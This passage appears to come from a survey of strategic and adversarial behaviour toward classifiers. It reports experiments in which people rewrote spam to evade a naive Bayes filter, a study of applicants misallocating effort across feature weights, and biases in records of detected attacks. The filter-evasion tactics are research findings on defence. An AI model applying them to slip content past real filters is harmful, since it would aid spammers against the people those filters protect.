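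A learner who can't run such an experiment might ask experts instead. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 177 people, including researchers and online workers, about how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The manipulation costs implied by the survey answers correlated with the measured costs at 0.75, but were generally too low. This is encouraging for adversarial risk analysis, although the Kenyan participants were ordinary phone users, not criminals.

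### Evading a spam filter by hand

In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (2016), Ke, Li and Vorobeychik recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to act as spammers. Each participant received a spam or phishing email and had 20 attempts to rewrite it to get it past a naive Bayes filter while staying close to the original. The first five attempts were practice. Participants earned $1 to $5 per task, depending on their best score, and completed 482 tasks in total.

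On about half of the tasks, chosen at random, the filter reversed 10% of its verdicts at random. The average score, on a scale from 10 to 100, was 27 with the ordinary filter and 20 with this noisy filter. The ordinary filter blocked 77% of attempts and the noisy one 82%.

The difference between 77% and 82% understates how much the noise confused people. Reversing 10% of verdicts lets through some messages that the filter would otherwise block, so if participants had written equally good disguises, the noisy filter would have blocked only about 72%. It blocked 82%, which means that without noise it would have blocked about 90% of the same messages. Participants also made slightly fewer edits when the filter was noisy.

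But the noise also meant that a participant could easily win by resending the original email unchanged. Each attempt had a 10% chance of getting through, so the chance of at least one success in the 15 attempts that counted was 79%, and an unchanged email earned the full $5. Lucas and colleagues described this weakness of randomised defences. Participants did not know that the filter was noisy, and on average they did worse. Professional spammers who send millions of messages would be more likely to notice the noise.

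Participants differed from the usual model of a cost-minimising spammer in other ways. About half of the tasks used a scoring rule that did not penalise synonyms or small misspellings. Yet synonyms made up less than 3% of edits, while changes of one or two letters made up more than 45%. After several failures in a row, participants spent less time on the next attempt, although such a spammer would have reason to keep searching.

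Evasion was also harder when the filter used more of the words in the original email. Ke and colleagues therefore warn against removing too many features from a spam filter. This finding comes from only ten emails, which may have differed in other ways.

The participants were not spammers, and each had 20 attempts and a few dollars at stake. Ke and colleagues could not recruit enough real spammers, and they assumed that evasion was mostly manual work. Attackers can now use language models to rewrite a message many times easily, so the participants' limited effort may be a poor guide to what current attackers do.

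### Dividing ten hours between features

People can misjudge which features matter even when they have complete information about a classifier. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people in the US to advise a relative applying to college. A chart showed how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application, such as the CV and the cover letter. Participants had ten hours to divide between the parts, and each extra hour on the same part eventually brought smaller gains.

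| Parts of the application | Weights | Participants with the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the most important part. Participants fell short of this by an average of 2.1 hours when there were two parts and 4.1 hours when there were four. With four unequal parts, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important one, where any time was wasted.

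The table makes the effect of unequal weights look larger than it probably is. With two similar parts, any plan that gave neither part more than six hours was correct, so someone who split the time evenly without looking at the chart got it right. With two unequal parts, only a split of eight hours and two hours was correct. Participants also earned $16 an hour for a hypothetical task that took about five and a half minutes, while a real applicant has much more reason to think carefully.

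Such mistakes can harm the learner as well as the applicant. Suppose a college gives 80% of the weight to an interview and 20% to a CV, and accepts applicants who score at least 60. An applicant with 40 points for the interview and 60 for the CV believes the weights are 60% and 40%. They raise their interview score by 14 points and their CV score by 9, which would give them exactly 60 under those weights. Their actual score is 57, and the college rejects them. If the applicant was qualified, the college loses a good student it would have accepted if they had understood the rule.

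Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that a learner can be better or worse off with biased applicants than with rational ones, depending on how many qualified and unqualified people fall short. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also models psychological biases in the applicant's decision.

### Crude methods and unseen successes

Much of the manipulation in these records was crude. Spammers sent messages that years-old filters could catch, Colombian officials reused whole sets of answers, and the people in the email experiment mostly changed letters. None of this required the optimisation that simulated attackers carry out. But crude attacks are the easiest to detect, so records of detected attacks can make attackers look less skilled than they are.

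Suppose 900 of 1,000 spam messages are crude and 100 are sophisticated, and a filter catches 90% of the crude ones and 20% of the sophisticated ones. It catches 810 crude messages and 20 sophisticated ones, so sophisticated messages make up only about 2% of the spam in its log, compared with 10% of all the spam. They make up 47% of the 170 messages that it misses.

The South African spam collections could have both kinds of bias. The owner of one built it with filters, blacklists and hand sorting, so it may lack messages that got past all of them. The other came from a school network behind a server that had already rejected some spam, so it contains only what that server let through. Spam traps avoid this because they keep everything they receive. But they miss messages that a criminal writes for one victim, which may be among the most sophisticated.

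In Colombia, Camacho and Conover found most of the suspicious records by looking for people with nearly the same answers, and others by looking for scores that the formula could not have produced or was very unlikely to produce. An official who varied the answers and let the program calculate a plausible score would have escaped both tests. The jump at 47 is better evidence of the overall scale of manipulation because it includes careful manipulation as well as careless copying, but it would not show false scores that an official spread evenly below the cutoff.

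Incident reports have a similar gap, because an organisation can report only the attacks it knows about. Published results for classifiers that screen for misuse of language models mostly come from tests around the time of release, so they show little about how accuracy changes over months of use.

A learner can reduce the gap by checking a random sample of the inputs it would otherwise accept. This costs money, and the first checks may be poorly targeted. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse a firm whose only way to learn how much applicants gain from faking is to audit them. Over *T* rounds, the firm's total loss from not knowing this at the start grows in proportion to √*T* if the gains vary smoothly between applicants, but to *T*^(2/3) if many applicants gain exactly the same amount. For 10,000 rounds, these are 100 and about 460, ignoring constant factors.
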